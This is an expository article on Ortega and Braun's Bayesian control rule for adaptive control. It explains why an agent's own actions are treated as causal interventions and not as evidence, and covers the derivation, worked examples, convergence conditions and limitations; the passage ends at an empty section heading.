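# The Bayesian control rule: adaptive control that treats an agent's own actions as causal interventions

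## Adaptive control, and why an agent's own actions are not evidence

The Bayesian control rule is a method for acting well in an environment whose behavior the agent does not initially know. The designer lists the environments the agent might face and supplies a policy for each one, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The agent keeps a probability for each environment on the list. At each step, it draws one environment according to these probabilities and follows that environment's policy. It then updates the probabilities using only what it observes as evidence, not its own action. Much of the theory behind the rule concerns why an agent's actions should not count as evidence.

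Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed the Bayesian control rule while they were at the University of Cambridge. They posted the first version of *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, which already used the rule's name, on the arXiv preprint server in October 2008. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) gives a short derivation, and they presented it at AGI 2010, the third Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) published the full account, with a proof of convergence, in August 2010 under the same title as the 2008 version.

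### Acting in an unknown environment

An engineer who knows how a system responds to every control signal can work out a good policy in advance. The JAIR paper's examples are hitting a target with a cannon in known weather, solving a maze with a map, and controlling a robot arm in a factory. If the weather is unknown, the map is missing, or the robot is on Mars, the problem becomes one of adaptive control, in which the agent has to learn how the environment behaves while acting in it. The agent produces an action, the environment returns an observation (such as a reward or a new position in the maze), and the agent acts again.

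Adaptive control is difficult because each action both earns reward now and shows the agent something about the environment. An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far (exploiting) may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying unfamiliar actions (exploring), it makes little use of what it learns.

In principle, a Bayes-optimal agent handles this trade-off perfectly. It starts with a probability for each possible environment and picks the actions that maximize its expected reward under those probabilities, including the value of what it will learn along the way. This is hard to compute because, to value its first action, the agent has to consider every observation that might follow, what it would then know, what it would do next, and so on to the end. With two actions and two observations per step, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps and more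 than a trillion after twenty.

Ortega and Braun illustrated the point in 2008 with a humanoid robot whose whole life is one planning problem. Its first action after "birth" would already have to strike the best balance between exploring and exploiting for all the years to come, and the time needed to compute such actions grows exponentially. Clever methods can solve some special cases exactly, including the bandits described below. But Ortega and Braun, citing a 2002 thesis by Michael Duff, call the general problem intractable even for simple toy examples. In a later review, they went further and called the use of expected utility to build adaptive agents "statistically questionable". The computational argument is the stronger of the two, since nobody disputes that a Bayes-optimal agent, if one could build it, would get the most reward on average under its own prior.

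### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William R. Thompson described a way to decide what to try that takes much less computation. Its usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers, each paying out with its own fixed probability. The player does not know these probabilities and wants as many payouts as possible.

A Bayesian player begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence has come in. Here a hypothesis is a complete list of payout rates, one per lever. After each pull, the player uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, which gives the probabilities of the same hypotheses in light of the evidence. To do this, the player multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

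In Thompson sampling, the player draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, pulls the lever that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates the posterior, and draws again for the next pull. Suppose that all payout rates were equally likely beforehand, that lever A has paid on 6 of 10 pulls, and that lever B has paid on 1 of 2. The expected rates are then 0.58 for A and 0.50 for B, so a greedy player would pull A. But B's rate is still very uncertain after only two pulls. A rate drawn at random for B beats one drawn for A with probability 5/13, so Thompson sampling pulls B about 38% of the time. As B's record grows, the rates drawn for it cluster around its true rate, so if A is better, the player rarely pulls B. Exploration therefore declines as uncertainty does, without a preset schedule.

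The Bayesian control rule extends this recipe from slot machines to environments in general. Ortega's online tutorial, *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, derives Thompson sampling as the special case of the rule for bandits. The term "Thompson sampling" does not appear in the 2010 paper because, as far as Ortega knows, he notes there, the method only got that name in a 2011 paper by Chapelle and Li.

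### Relative entropy, and a first attempt that fails

Ortega and Braun came to the rule from data compression. An efficient code gives short codewords to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols, so whoever designs the code needs to know how common each symbol is. Relative entropy is the price of getting this wrong. If the true distribution is $Q$ and the designer built the code for $P$, the average number of extra bits per symbol is

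$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

If a source emits 1 with probability 0.9, a code built for a fair coin uses about 0.53 more bits per symbol than the optimal code, which is built for the source's true distribution.

An observer may know that data come from one of several sources without knowing which one. For such an observer, the predictor with the lowest expected relative entropy from the true source is the Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. Ortega and Braun wanted a counterpart to this already well-known result for an agent that also acts. They assumed a tailored agent for each possible environment, and looked for the single agent whose stream of actions and observations deviates least, on average, from that of the agent tailored to its actual environment.

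The first attempt put the whole stream into the mixture and updated on both actions and observations. The mathematics is the same as before, but the resulting agent doesn't work. A problem with only two boxes shows why.

### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, sets up the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone then builds a probabilistic model from records of the expert's games, with three variables: the location of the prize $\theta$, the box opened $a$, and the result $o$, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog.

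The model is faultless as a predictor of the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it gives probability 1 to the prize being there, which is correct because the expert knew where the prize was.

Then the model has to play by itself, without seeing $\theta$. It gives each box probability 1/2, so the agent picks at random, and say it picks box 1. If the agent conditions on that choice, meaning that it updates on the value as evidence about whatever produced it, Bayes' rule gives

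$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1.$$

The agent now predicts the prize with probability 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. It is treating its own coin flip as evidence of where the prize is, even though the box it picks will contain a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The calculation went wrong at the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$. That factor describes how the expert chooses, with the location of the prize in view. The agent chose without it. What the agent did was an intervention, written $do(a)$: it set the variable from outside, so the value carries no information about its usual causes. To compute the effect, replace $P(a\mid\theta)$ with a probability that does not depend on $\theta$. It then cancels from Bayes' rule, the location keeps its prior probability of 1/2, and the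 prediction becomes

$$P(o=+1\mid do(a=1))=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

This is the right answer, and it doesn't depend on the expert being perfect. If the expert opened the right box only 90% of the time, the agent that conditions on its own coin flip would expect the prize with probability 0.9, but the correct probability would still be 1/2. The two calculations agree only if the agent can see $\theta$ before it chooses, because its choice then adds no information about $\theta$.

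### One missing factor

The general point fits in a comparison of two posteriors. Write $h$ for a hypothesis about the environment. Conditioning on an action and its result gives

$$P(h\mid a,o)=\frac{P(h)\,P(a\mid h)\,P(o\mid h,a)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(a\mid h')\,P(o\mid h',a)},$$

while intervening gives

$$P(h\mid do(a),o)=\frac{P(h)\,P(o\mid h,a)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(o\mid h',a)}.$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid h)$ but keeps $P(o\mid h,a)$, so it still uses the action. The agent can't learn anything from the frog without knowing which box it opened. After $do(a=1)$ and $o=-1$, the probability that the prize is in box 2 is 1 under the second formula. Under the first, it is zero divided by zero, because the agent had already given the frog probability zero.

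The JAIR paper makes the same point with a statistician who fits a model to some data and draws a simulated data point from it. She would never add that point to her data set, because it only reflects what she already believed. But suppose the source then takes her simulated point and returns a new, real one that depends on it. She now has to use the simulated value to interpret the real one, but must not treat the simulated value itself as evidence about the source. Ordinary conditioning cannot use the value without also treating it as evidence.

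The error can compound over many rounds. Ortega and Braun simulated an agent that might be in either of two worlds. The policy for world 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, and world 1 returns observation 1 with probability 0.6. For world 0, action 0 and observation 0 have these probabilities instead. Suppose the agent is in world 0 and conditions on its own actions as well as its observations. It is equally likely to choose either action first. If it chooses action 1, its odds become 9 to 1 in favor of world 1, the wrong world, and an observation of 0 only lowers them to 6 to 1. It then chooses action 1 again with probability 79%, and treats that choice as further evidence for world 1. In the simulations, this agent sometimes settled on the right world and sometimes settled permanently on the wrong one. The agent that treated its actions as interventions found the right world every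 time. The example is very small and Ortega and Braun chose its numbers, so it cannot show how often the problem arises in practice, but it does show that more data does not always correct the error.

### The causal order has to be known

Conditioning requires only the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of values, but intervening also requires knowing which variable depends on which. In the prize-or-frog problem, the location of the prize comes first and the expert's choice depends on it. If a host instead waited for the player to point at a box and then put the prize inside, a record of the games would look exactly the same, with the prize always in the chosen box and each box coming up half the time. But the choice would now determine where the prize is, and Ortega and colleagues show that $P(\theta\mid do(a))$ then equals $P(\theta\mid a)$. An agent that picks box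 1 at random in this game should expect the prize with probability 1, a belief that would be a delusion in the original game.

Ortega's tutorial gives a more everyday example. A rising barometer is evidence of good weather, but forcing the mercury up by hand is not. Someone who wrongly believed that barometers cause the weather would reverse the causal direction in the calculation and expect sunshine after forcing the mercury up.

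The Bayesian control rule therefore takes the causal order as given. Ortega and Braun assume that the environment comes first, and that each later action or observation may depend on it and on all earlier actions and observations. This is easy to defend for a maze, whose shape was fixed before the agent entered. But the order is still an assumption, and if it is wrong, the agent's updates will be wrong however much data it collects.

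### Control theory already manages without this

Engineers built working adaptive controllers for decades without mentioning interventions. Ortega and Braun raise this objection themselves, asking "why bother about interventions?"

Standard methods get the right update without explicitly treating actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues point out that in control theory and reinforcement learning, the agent stands outside the probabilistic model. An action is a parameter set from outside, and each value selects a different distribution over observations. A practitioner may say she is "conditioning on the action", but her model contains no $P(a\mid h)$ that would make the action count as evidence, so she arrives at the second of the two formulas above. Ortega and Braun make a similar argument about whole policies. A decision maker who settles on one policy in advance has given it probability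 1, so she learns nothing new from seeing it carried out, and conditioning and intervening give the same result.

So the objection is correct about ordinary practice. Anyone who programs Thompson sampling for a bandit in the usual way, by counting each lever's payouts and failures, already treats actions as interventions and doesn't need to change anything.

The distinction starts to matter when actions are random variables in the agent's own model. The Bayesian control rule deliberately treats them this way, because the agent is uncertain which policy is right and becomes less uncertain as it acts. Ortega and Braun also claim more broadly that drawing inferences from one's own actions is logically inconsistent, citing Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on paradoxes of choice. Philosophers still dispute this, but the case for the rule does not depend on it. Even someone who treats her own choices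 as evidence would arrive at 1/2 in the prize-or-frog problem, as long as her model correctly attributed the choice to a coin flip. The deluded agent's model attributed it to an expert. Any system that learns $P(a\mid h)$ from the behavior of someone better informed, and then uses the same model to act, can make this mistake, including a language model that continues its own text.

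## How to build and run the Bayesian control rule

The Bayesian control rule uses this kind of model. For each environment on its list, the model contains the action probabilities of an agent that knows it is in that environment. An agent following the rule acts on these probabilities without knowing which environment is the real one. It avoids self-delusion because it uses them only to choose its next action, never to update its beliefs about the environment.

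### The procedure

Ortega and Braun call the building block an operation mode. It pairs a hypothesis about the environment with the policy designed for it. The designer does steps 1 to 3 once, and the agent then repeats steps 4 to 7 for as long as it runs.

1. List the environments the agent might face. For each one, state the probability of every observation after every history and action.
2. Attach to each environment the policy that suits it. Each pair is now an operation mode.
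3. Give each mode a prior probability.
4. Draw one mode at random according to the current probabilities.
5. Take an action from that mode's policy.
6. Receive the observation.
7. Multiply each mode's probability by the probability its hypothesis gave to that observation after that action. Rescale so that the results add up to one, and go back to step 4.

In symbols, $m$ is an operation mode and $P(m)$ its prior probability. The action and observation at step $t$ are $a_t$ and $o_t$. The subscript $<t$ means everything before step $t$, and $\le t$ includes step $t$. Mode $m$ then consists of a policy $P(a_t\mid m,a_{<t},o_{<t})$ and a hypothesis $P(o_t\mid m,a_{\le t},o_{<t})$. The agent chooses its next action with probability

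$$P(a_t\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})=\sum_m P(a_t\mid m,a_{<t},o_{<t})\,P(m\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t}),$$

and after the observation it updates each mode by

$$P(m\mid do(a_{\le t}),o_{\le t})=\frac{P(o_t\mid m,a_{\le t},o_{<t})\,P(m\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})}{\sum_{m'}P(o_t\mid m',a_{\le t},o_{<t})\,P(m'\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})}.$$

A program doesn't have to compute the sum in the action equation, because drawing a mode and then an action from that mode's policy gives every action the right probability. The update equation leaves out the policy but keeps the latest action, $a_t$. The summary box in the JAIR paper omits $a_t$ from the likelihood, but the paper's theorem includes it, so a copy of the rule from the box needs $a_t$ added back.

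The choice of prior has a limited effect on prediction. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule in terms of coding and shows that if the true environment has prior probability $w$, the agent needs at most $-\log_2 w$ extra bits to encode its observations over the whole run, whatever actions it takes. With 1,000 equally likely environments, that is about ten bits in total. But an agent can predict well along the path it takes without ever identifying the environment. And if the designer gives an environment a prior of zero, or forgets to list it, no evidence can raise its probability above zero.

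### An example with two levers

Suppose a slot machine has two levers and two possible modes. In mode 1, lever 1 pays with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.2. In mode 2, these probabilities are swapped. Each mode's policy is to always pull the better lever for that mode. The agent starts by giving each mode probability 1/2.

Suppose the agent draws mode 1, pulls lever 1 and gets nothing. Mode 1 gave this result a probability of 0.2 and mode 2 gave it 0.8, so the new probability of mode 1 is

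$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.2.$$

The next draw will be mode 2 with probability 0.8. If it is, and lever 2 pays, the probability of mode 2 rises to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. Every result on this machine multiplies or divides the odds by four, so later results can always correct misleading early ones.

In the same game, the naive Bayesian mixture also updates on its own actions. A pull of lever 1 has probability 1 under mode 1's policy and 0 under mode 2's, so the pull alone sets the agent's probability for mode 1 to 1 and for mode 2 to 0, before the agent sees whether the machine pays. The loss that follows changes nothing, because multiplying mode 2's zero probability by any likelihood still gives zero. The agent therefore pulls lever 1 forever. Since its first pull was a coin flip, it had an even chance of getting stuck on the lever that pays 20% of the time.

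The zeros make the example extreme, but the same kind of agent could also settle permanently on the wrong world in the earlier two-world simulation, where neither policy ruled out any action.

### Deriving the rule

Both agents come from the same calculation, with one term changed. The aim is to find the agent whose behavior deviates least, on average, from that of the agent tailored to the real environment.

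Write $z$ for the history before step $t$, $a$ for the next action, and $R(a\mid z)$ for the action probabilities of a candidate agent. The candidate's expected relative entropy from the tailored agent, for this one action, is

$$\sum_m P(m)\sum_z P(z\mid m)\sum_a P(a\mid m,z)\log_2\frac{P(a\mid m,z)}{R(a\mid z)}.$$

The innermost sum is the relative entropy for one mode and one history, and the other two sums average it over histories and over modes. Each observation has a matching expression, and the full criterion adds up all of these expressions over time.

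The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and the candidate appears only in the one being subtracted. The other is a constant, so it can't affect which candidate is best. By Bayes' rule, $P(m)P(z\mid m)=P(z)P(m\mid z)$, and what remains is

$$-\sum_z P(z)\sum_a\Big[\sum_m P(m\mid z)\,P(a\mid m,z)\Big]\log_2 R(a\mid z).$$

The bracket is a mixture of the policies, each weighted by its mode's posterior probability. For each history, the sum over $a$ is a cross-entropy, the average codeword length when symbols come from the mixture but the code is designed for $R$. This average is shortest when the code is designed for the distribution the symbols come from, so the best $R$ is the mixture itself. The factor $P(z)$ only scales each history's contribution, so the minimization over all modes and futures splits into a separate problem for each history, solved by that history's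 mixture.

That solution is the naive mixture. Its weights $P(m\mid z)$ are ordinary posteriors, so they contain the factor $P(a_\tau\mid m,a_{<\tau},o_{<\tau})$ for every past action $a_\tau$. The algebra is correct, but the criterion averages over the wrong histories. $P(z\mid m)$ is the probability that the tailored agent would produce history $z$, and that agent knows the environment, like the expert in the prize-or-frog problem, while the agent that the designer switches on does not.

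Ortega and Braun therefore repeat the minimization with past actions as interventions. In place of $P(z\mid m)$ they put

$$P(do(a_{<t}),o_{<t}\mid m)=\prod_{\tau<t}P(o_\tau\mid m,a_{\le\tau},o_{<\tau}),$$

in which the action factors have become 1. Strictly, each sequence of past actions now defines a criterion of its own, but all these criteria have the same solution, again because the weights on histories don't matter. The remaining steps go through unchanged. The result, Theorem 1 of the JAIR paper, is the mixture whose weights are proportional to the prior times the probabilities of the observations, which is the Bayesian control rule. The observation half of the criterion gives the agent's predictions, with the same weights.

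The theorem doesn't prove that actions should count as interventions, because that assumption went into the criterion. The case for it has to rest on the causal argument. What the theorem adds is a reason to choose actions at random. After the first loss in the two-lever game, mode 1 has probability 0.2, and a candidate that pulls lever 1 with probability $p$ has a cross-entropy of

$$-0.2\log_2 p-0.8\log_2(1-p).$$

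This is lowest at $p=0.2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. An agent that ruled out lever 1 would incur an infinite penalty if mode 1 were true. This penalty makes the rule explore, although the criterion contains no term for the value of information.

### How it generalizes Thompson sampling

If each policy maximizes expected reward in its own environment, the procedure is Thompson sampling, as Veness and colleagues note. The two-lever agent above is an example. But the derivation uses only each policy's action probabilities after each history, so a policy may be random, may depend on the whole history, and may be designed for a goal other than reward.

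Veness and colleagues found a use for random policies in bandits whose payout rates jump at unknown times. If a neglected lever becomes the best one while the current favorite pays as before, an agent that keeps pulling the favorite sees no sign of the change. So besides the policy that always pulls the best lever, they tried one that pulls a random lever with probability $1/\sqrt{l}$ in a stretch of $l$ steps between jumps. That is 10% of the time in a stretch of 100 steps and 1% in a stretch of 10,000. An agent that knew the payout rates would have no reason to pull levers at random, but the designer builds this extra exploration into the modes because drawing from the posterior may not supply enough of it.

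*Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) has two agents play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent's hypotheses are the possible frequencies with which its opponent shows heads, and the policy for each hypothesis is the best reply to that frequency. In each round, each agent draws a frequency from its posterior and plays the best reply to it. In the paper's simulation, the agents settled near the game's equilibrium, where both show heads half the time. Ortega's tutorial, *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, also lists random trajectories for a controller to follow and behavior recorded from real systems as possible modes.

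In the 2013 paper, Ortega and Braun also argue that Thompson sampling is a principled method, not just a useful heuristic. An agent that can't compute its best policy is uncertain what that policy is, and a Bayesian represents that uncertainty with a probability distribution. Probability theory and the rules for interventions then give the distribution over the next action. Ortega and Braun say their agent differs from the Bayes-optimal agent in the order of two operations. The Bayes-optimal agent averages over its hypotheses and then picks the best action, while theirs draws a single hypothesis and then picks the best action for it.

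The argument is sound up to the last step. Probability theory gives the probability that each action is the tailored agent's choice, but it doesn't justify choosing an action by sampling from those probabilities. That step comes from the relative-entropy criterion, and someone who cares only about reward needs another reason to accept it. In the two-lever game, pulling lever 2 after the first loss has an expected payout of 0.68. Both levers are equally informative on this machine, so a Bayes-optimal agent would pull lever 2. An agent following the Bayesian control rule pulls lever 1 a fifth of the time, which lowers its expected payout to about 0.61 and gives it no extra information.

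### Where the operation modes come from

The designer has to supply the modes, and constructing them is most of the designer's work. The direct method is to compute the reward-maximizing policy for each hypothesis in advance. Each policy requires solving a planning problem for a known environment, which is much easier than Bayes-optimal planning, but Ortega and Braun warn that it is still intractable in many cases. This method suits a short list of simple environments.

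The Bayesian control rule is easy to run on bandits, even though there are infinitely many possible payout rates. Suppose every combination of rates is equally likely at first, and lever $j$ has paid $r_j$ times and failed $f_j$ times. The posterior for its rate is then a Beta distribution with parameters $r_j+1$ and $f_j+1$, so Thompson sampling needs only two counters per lever. It takes so little computation because the best policy for a known bandit is obvious and the posterior remains a Beta distribution after each update, conveniences that few other problems offer.

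Veness and colleagues keep much of this efficiency when the payout rates jump. They consider only the stretches produced by repeatedly halving the run, because there are far too many ways to cut a long run into arbitrary stretches. In a run of $2^D$ steps, only $D+1$ of these stretches contain the current step, or 21 for a run of about a million steps. The agent draws one of these $D+1$ stretches according to its posterior probability, draws payout rates from the Beta distributions for that stretch, and acts.

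A Markov decision process is harder. It has a set of states, and each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability, both of which depend on the current state. An agent could sample a complete table of transition probabilities from the posterior, solve for the best policy, take one action, and discard the policy. Ortega and Braun call this the "brute-force" agent, and it has to solve a full planning problem at every step.

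Their alternative is to treat the solution itself as the unknown. The best policy satisfies an optimality equation,

$$Q(x,a)+\rho=r(x,a)+E\big[\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\mid x,a\big].$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $x'$ the next one, $r(x,a)$ the reward, and $\rho$ the best average reward per step that any policy can reach. $Q(x,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $x$ and act optimally from then on. An operation mode consists of a value for $\rho$ and a full table of $Q$-values. Its policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$-value in the current state. Rearranging the equation gives its hypothesis, that the reward will be about $Q(x,a)+\rho-\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$. If $Q(x,a)$ is 5, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the best $Q$-value in the next state is 5.1, the predicted reward is about 0.2.

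To draw a mode from the posterior, the agent uses a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given the current values of all the others. At each step it redraws $\rho$ and then the $Q$-value of each action in the states visited so far. This avoids planning, but the work per step grows with the number of states visited. The sampler is also only approximate, because it treats the gap between predicted and actual reward as normally distributed noise, although the gap depends on which state came next, and because it holds the maximum terms fixed while it redraws each $Q$-value. Ortega and Braun (2010) point out in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* that $\rho$ and the $Q$-values don't determine the transition probabilities, and they assume that every mode predicts the next state equally well. The agent therefore learns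 only from how well the rewards fit the equation. Theorem 1 covers the exact rule, which this program only approximates.

Control engineers have a standard problem in which planning costs little, the linear-quadratic regulator. The next state is a linear function of the current state $x_t$ and the control signal $u_t$, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t+\xi_t.$$

The cost is quadratic in both. If the engineer knows the matrices $F$ and $G$, a standard formula, the Riccati equation, gives the best controller. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Adaptive Control in Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Braun and Ortega, 2010) treats the case where $F$ and $G$ are unknown. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities, maintains a normal distribution over their entries. At every step the agent draws one pair of matrices from this distribution, solves the Riccati equation for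 that pair, and applies the resulting controller. Engineers usually treat the average estimate as the true value. Someone who already does this at every step can switch to the Bayesian control rule by replacing the average with a random draw, which adds almost no computation.

Braun and Ortega also tried a version for when the cost function is unknown too. It infers the $Q$-values directly from the observed costs, much as in the Markov case. This is difficult for three reasons: the costs depend on the unknowns in a highly nonlinear way, the matrix of unknowns has to stay positive definite, and its entries often differ by orders of magnitude. They found ways around the first two problems but not the third. As a result, the method couldn't handle the model of a moving hand they had used to test the other version, so they tested this one on a massless particle.

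### Modes with different causal structures

All these constructions assume that the designer knows which variables depend on which. Ortega and Braun relax this assumption in the 2013 paper by letting the modes differ in their causal order. Their example is a device with a green and a red light that tend to match. Either green causes red or red causes green, each with probability 1/2. The light that is the cause is on half the time, and the other matches it with probability 3/4.

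Seeing both lights on is no help, since both hypotheses give this the same probability. But suppose the agent switches the green light on by hand and then sees that red is on as well. If green causes red, this had probability 3/4. If red causes green, the switch had no effect on red, which was on with probability 1/2. The posterior for "green causes red" is therefore

$$\frac{\frac34\cdot\frac12}{\frac34\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\frac35.$$

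If red had stayed off, it would have been 1/3. For each trial, the agent draws a hypothesis, and the policy attached to that hypothesis determines which light to switch. In simulations of ten runs for each causal direction, the agent identified the correct direction with high confidence. The designer still has to list the candidate causal structures in advance, as with any other set of environments.

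## How well the rule learns, and where it fails

### Two simulations from 2010

In the JAIR paper, Ortega and Braun tested the rule on two problems. The first was a slot machine with ten levers. Each agent played 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls, with new random payout rates for each run. They compared the rule with two other methods. One used Gittins indices, which score each lever by its estimated payout plus the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the lever with the highest index is Bayes-optimal for this kind of problem when rewards are discounted. The other method, epsilon-greedy, pulls the lever with the best record except for an occasional random pull.

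The rule eventually matched the Gittins indices but earned clearly less early on. The indices took several hours to compute beforehand, while the rule needed no preparation. The epsilon-greedy agent stopped improving and pulled the best lever only about 60% of the time, but it was a weak baseline. Ortega and Braun give its probability of a random pull as $0.1\times0.99^{-t}$, which would grow with time. If that is a misprint and the probability shrank instead, the agent made only about ten random pulls per run, or about one per lever.

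In the second test, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.5 and sent the agent to a random square. Crossing one of the grid's one-way membranes gave a reward of 1. The membranes formed upside-down cups that the agent could enter from any side but leave only through the bottom, so a poor learner could settle for circling through a cup. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. The comparison algorithm was R-learning, which dates from the 1990s and also learns $Q$-values and an average reward.

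Over ten runs, the rule's agent reached an average reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning reached 0.306 with a middle level of exploration, 0.231 with more and 0.205 with less. At the middle and lowest levels, R-learning improved faster at first, and the rule overtook it only after about 125,000 steps. Ortega and Braun attribute the slow start to a nearly flat posterior, which made the early actions close to random. The test shows that their approximate Gibbs sampler can find a good policy, but ten runs on one small grid against one algorithm are weak evidence of how the rule compares with other methods.

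### What the convergence theorem requires

The rule does not always end up with the right policy, but Ortega and Braun prove that it does if the number of operation modes is finite and two conditions hold. The proof appears in the JAIR paper and separately in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010).

Write $m^*$ for the true mode and $m$ for a rival. The evidence against the rival after $t$ steps is

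$$d_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\ln\frac{P(o_\tau\mid m^*,a_{\le\tau},o_{<\tau})}{P(o_\tau\mid m,a_{\le\tau},o_{<\tau})}.$$

The rival's posterior probability is at most $e^{-d_t}P(m)/P(m^*)$, so it goes to zero if $d_t$ grows without limit. Whether $d_t$ does so depends on the agent's actions, since an agent that never pulls a lever learns nothing about it.

The first condition, boundedness, limits how much the evidence an agent collects can depend on luck. For every $\delta>0$ there must be a constant $C$ such that, whichever mode's policy the agent runs and over whichever steps, the evidence stays within $C$ of its expected amount with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the first action shuts the agent into one of two rooms at random, and the modes disagree only about what happens in one room. In half the runs the evidence keeps growing, and in the other half it stays at zero, so it doesn't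 stay close to the average in either case. An agent in the room where the modes agree never finds out which mode is true.

Even without such accidents, the agent may be unable to rule out every rival. The *core* of $m^*$ is the set of modes that the agent can't rule out by following $m^*$'s policy. More exactly, a mode is outside the core if the expected evidence against it grows without limit whenever the agent follows $m^*$'s policy with at least some fixed probability at every step. If the true mode has lever 1 paying with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.2, its policy only pulls lever 1. A rival that gives lever 2 a rate of 0.5 but agrees about lever 1 is therefore in the core, while a rival that gives lever 1 a rate of 0.4 is outside it. Under boundedness, the posteriors of all modes outside the core go to zero, but the posteriors of modes inside it may not.

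The second condition, consistency, makes the survivors harmless. If $m$ is in the core of $m^*$, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a time $t_0$ after which

$$\big|P(a_t\mid m,a_{<t},o_{<t})-P(a_t\mid m^*,a_{<t},o_{<t})\big|<\varepsilon$$

for every history and action. (The preprint has $m^*$ in both terms by mistake.) In other words, a rival that the true policy can't expose must come to recommend the same actions. To see what goes wrong otherwise, take a machine with three levers and two modes that disagree only about lever 3. Both say that lever 1 pays 0.8 and lever 2 pays 0.5, but the designer has attached "pull lever 1" to the true mode and "pull lever 2" to the rival. Nobody ever pulls lever 3, so the posterior stays at one half each and the agent wastes half its pulls forever. Ortega and Braun compare consistency to the sure-thing principle of decision theory: if two hypotheses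 differ only in something irrelevant to the choice, the choice should be the same under both.

Both conditions are much stronger than the rule needs. On the two-lever machine used earlier, the expected evidence after 100 pulls is 60 factors of four, with a typical deviation of 8. After 10,000 pulls, it is 6,000 factors, with a typical deviation of 80. The deviations keep growing, so no constant $C$ bounds them, and the boundedness condition, read literally, excludes even this machine. The agent still learns because the expected evidence grows much faster than the deviation.

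Ordinary bandits violate consistency too. Suppose lever 1 pays 0.8 and lever 2 pays 0.2, and the rival has the right value for lever 1 but puts lever 2 at 0.9. The rival is in the core but has a different best lever, which violates consistency. The agent still learns to reject the rival, because every time it draws the rival, it pulls lever 2 and gets evidence against the 0.9 estimate. Ortega and Braun's summary calls the conditions "necessary", but their theorem shows only that they are sufficient, and it does not cover the bandits in their own simulation, which also had infinitely many modes.

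### Ten identical actions in a row

The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the rule learns, and Ortega and Braun give an example in which it is extremely slow. In environment 1, the agent earns a reward only by taking action A $k$ times in a row, and any B sends it back to the start. Environment 2 is the same with A and B swapped. The agent has one mode for each environment and begins with probability 1/2 on each.

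A Bayes-optimal agent plays A $k$ times in a row. If it receives the reward, it knows it is in environment 1, and otherwise in environment 2. The Bayesian control rule draws a mode at every step. Both modes predict no reward until one action has been played $k$ times in a row, so until then the posterior stays the same and the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. The first such run of either action reveals the environment, but it takes $2^k-1$ steps on average to complete. That is 1,023 steps instead of 10 for $k=10$, and over a million instead of 20 for $k=20$.

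In the bandit simulation, Ortega and Braun argued that actively seeking information helps only in the initial phase, because every method depends on the same Bayesian estimate converging. That is true here too, but the initial phase is exponentially long. The relative-entropy criterion doesn't penalize the delay, since it compares the agent with the tailored one action at a time, and at each step a coin flip is the best match to an unknown tailored agent. A naive agent that took its first A as evidence for environment 1 would keep playing A and complete the row. The Bayesian control rule stops the agent from treating its own actions as evidence, which also removes this persistence.

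Ortega and Braun suggest restoring persistence by holding each sampled mode for several steps. This changes the agent's actions but not how it updates its beliefs. With $k=10$, holding each sample for two steps cuts the average from 1,023 steps to 62, holding it for five cuts it to 15, and holding it for ten matches the Bayes-optimal agent.

However, the designer has to know roughly how long a commitment the environment demands, and that length may grow. In Ortega and Braun's example, the environment requires a row of $10\sqrt t$ identical actions at time $t$. A Bayes-optimal agent that starts at once meets the requirement at step 100, when it needs 100 identical actions. An agent that redraws its sample at every step has a chance of less than one in $10^{28}$ of ever completing a row. Holding each sample for ten steps raises the chance, but only to under 1%, because the required row soon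 becomes longer than any lucky streak. Holding a sample for 100 steps would succeed here but would fail if the requirement grew fast enough.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

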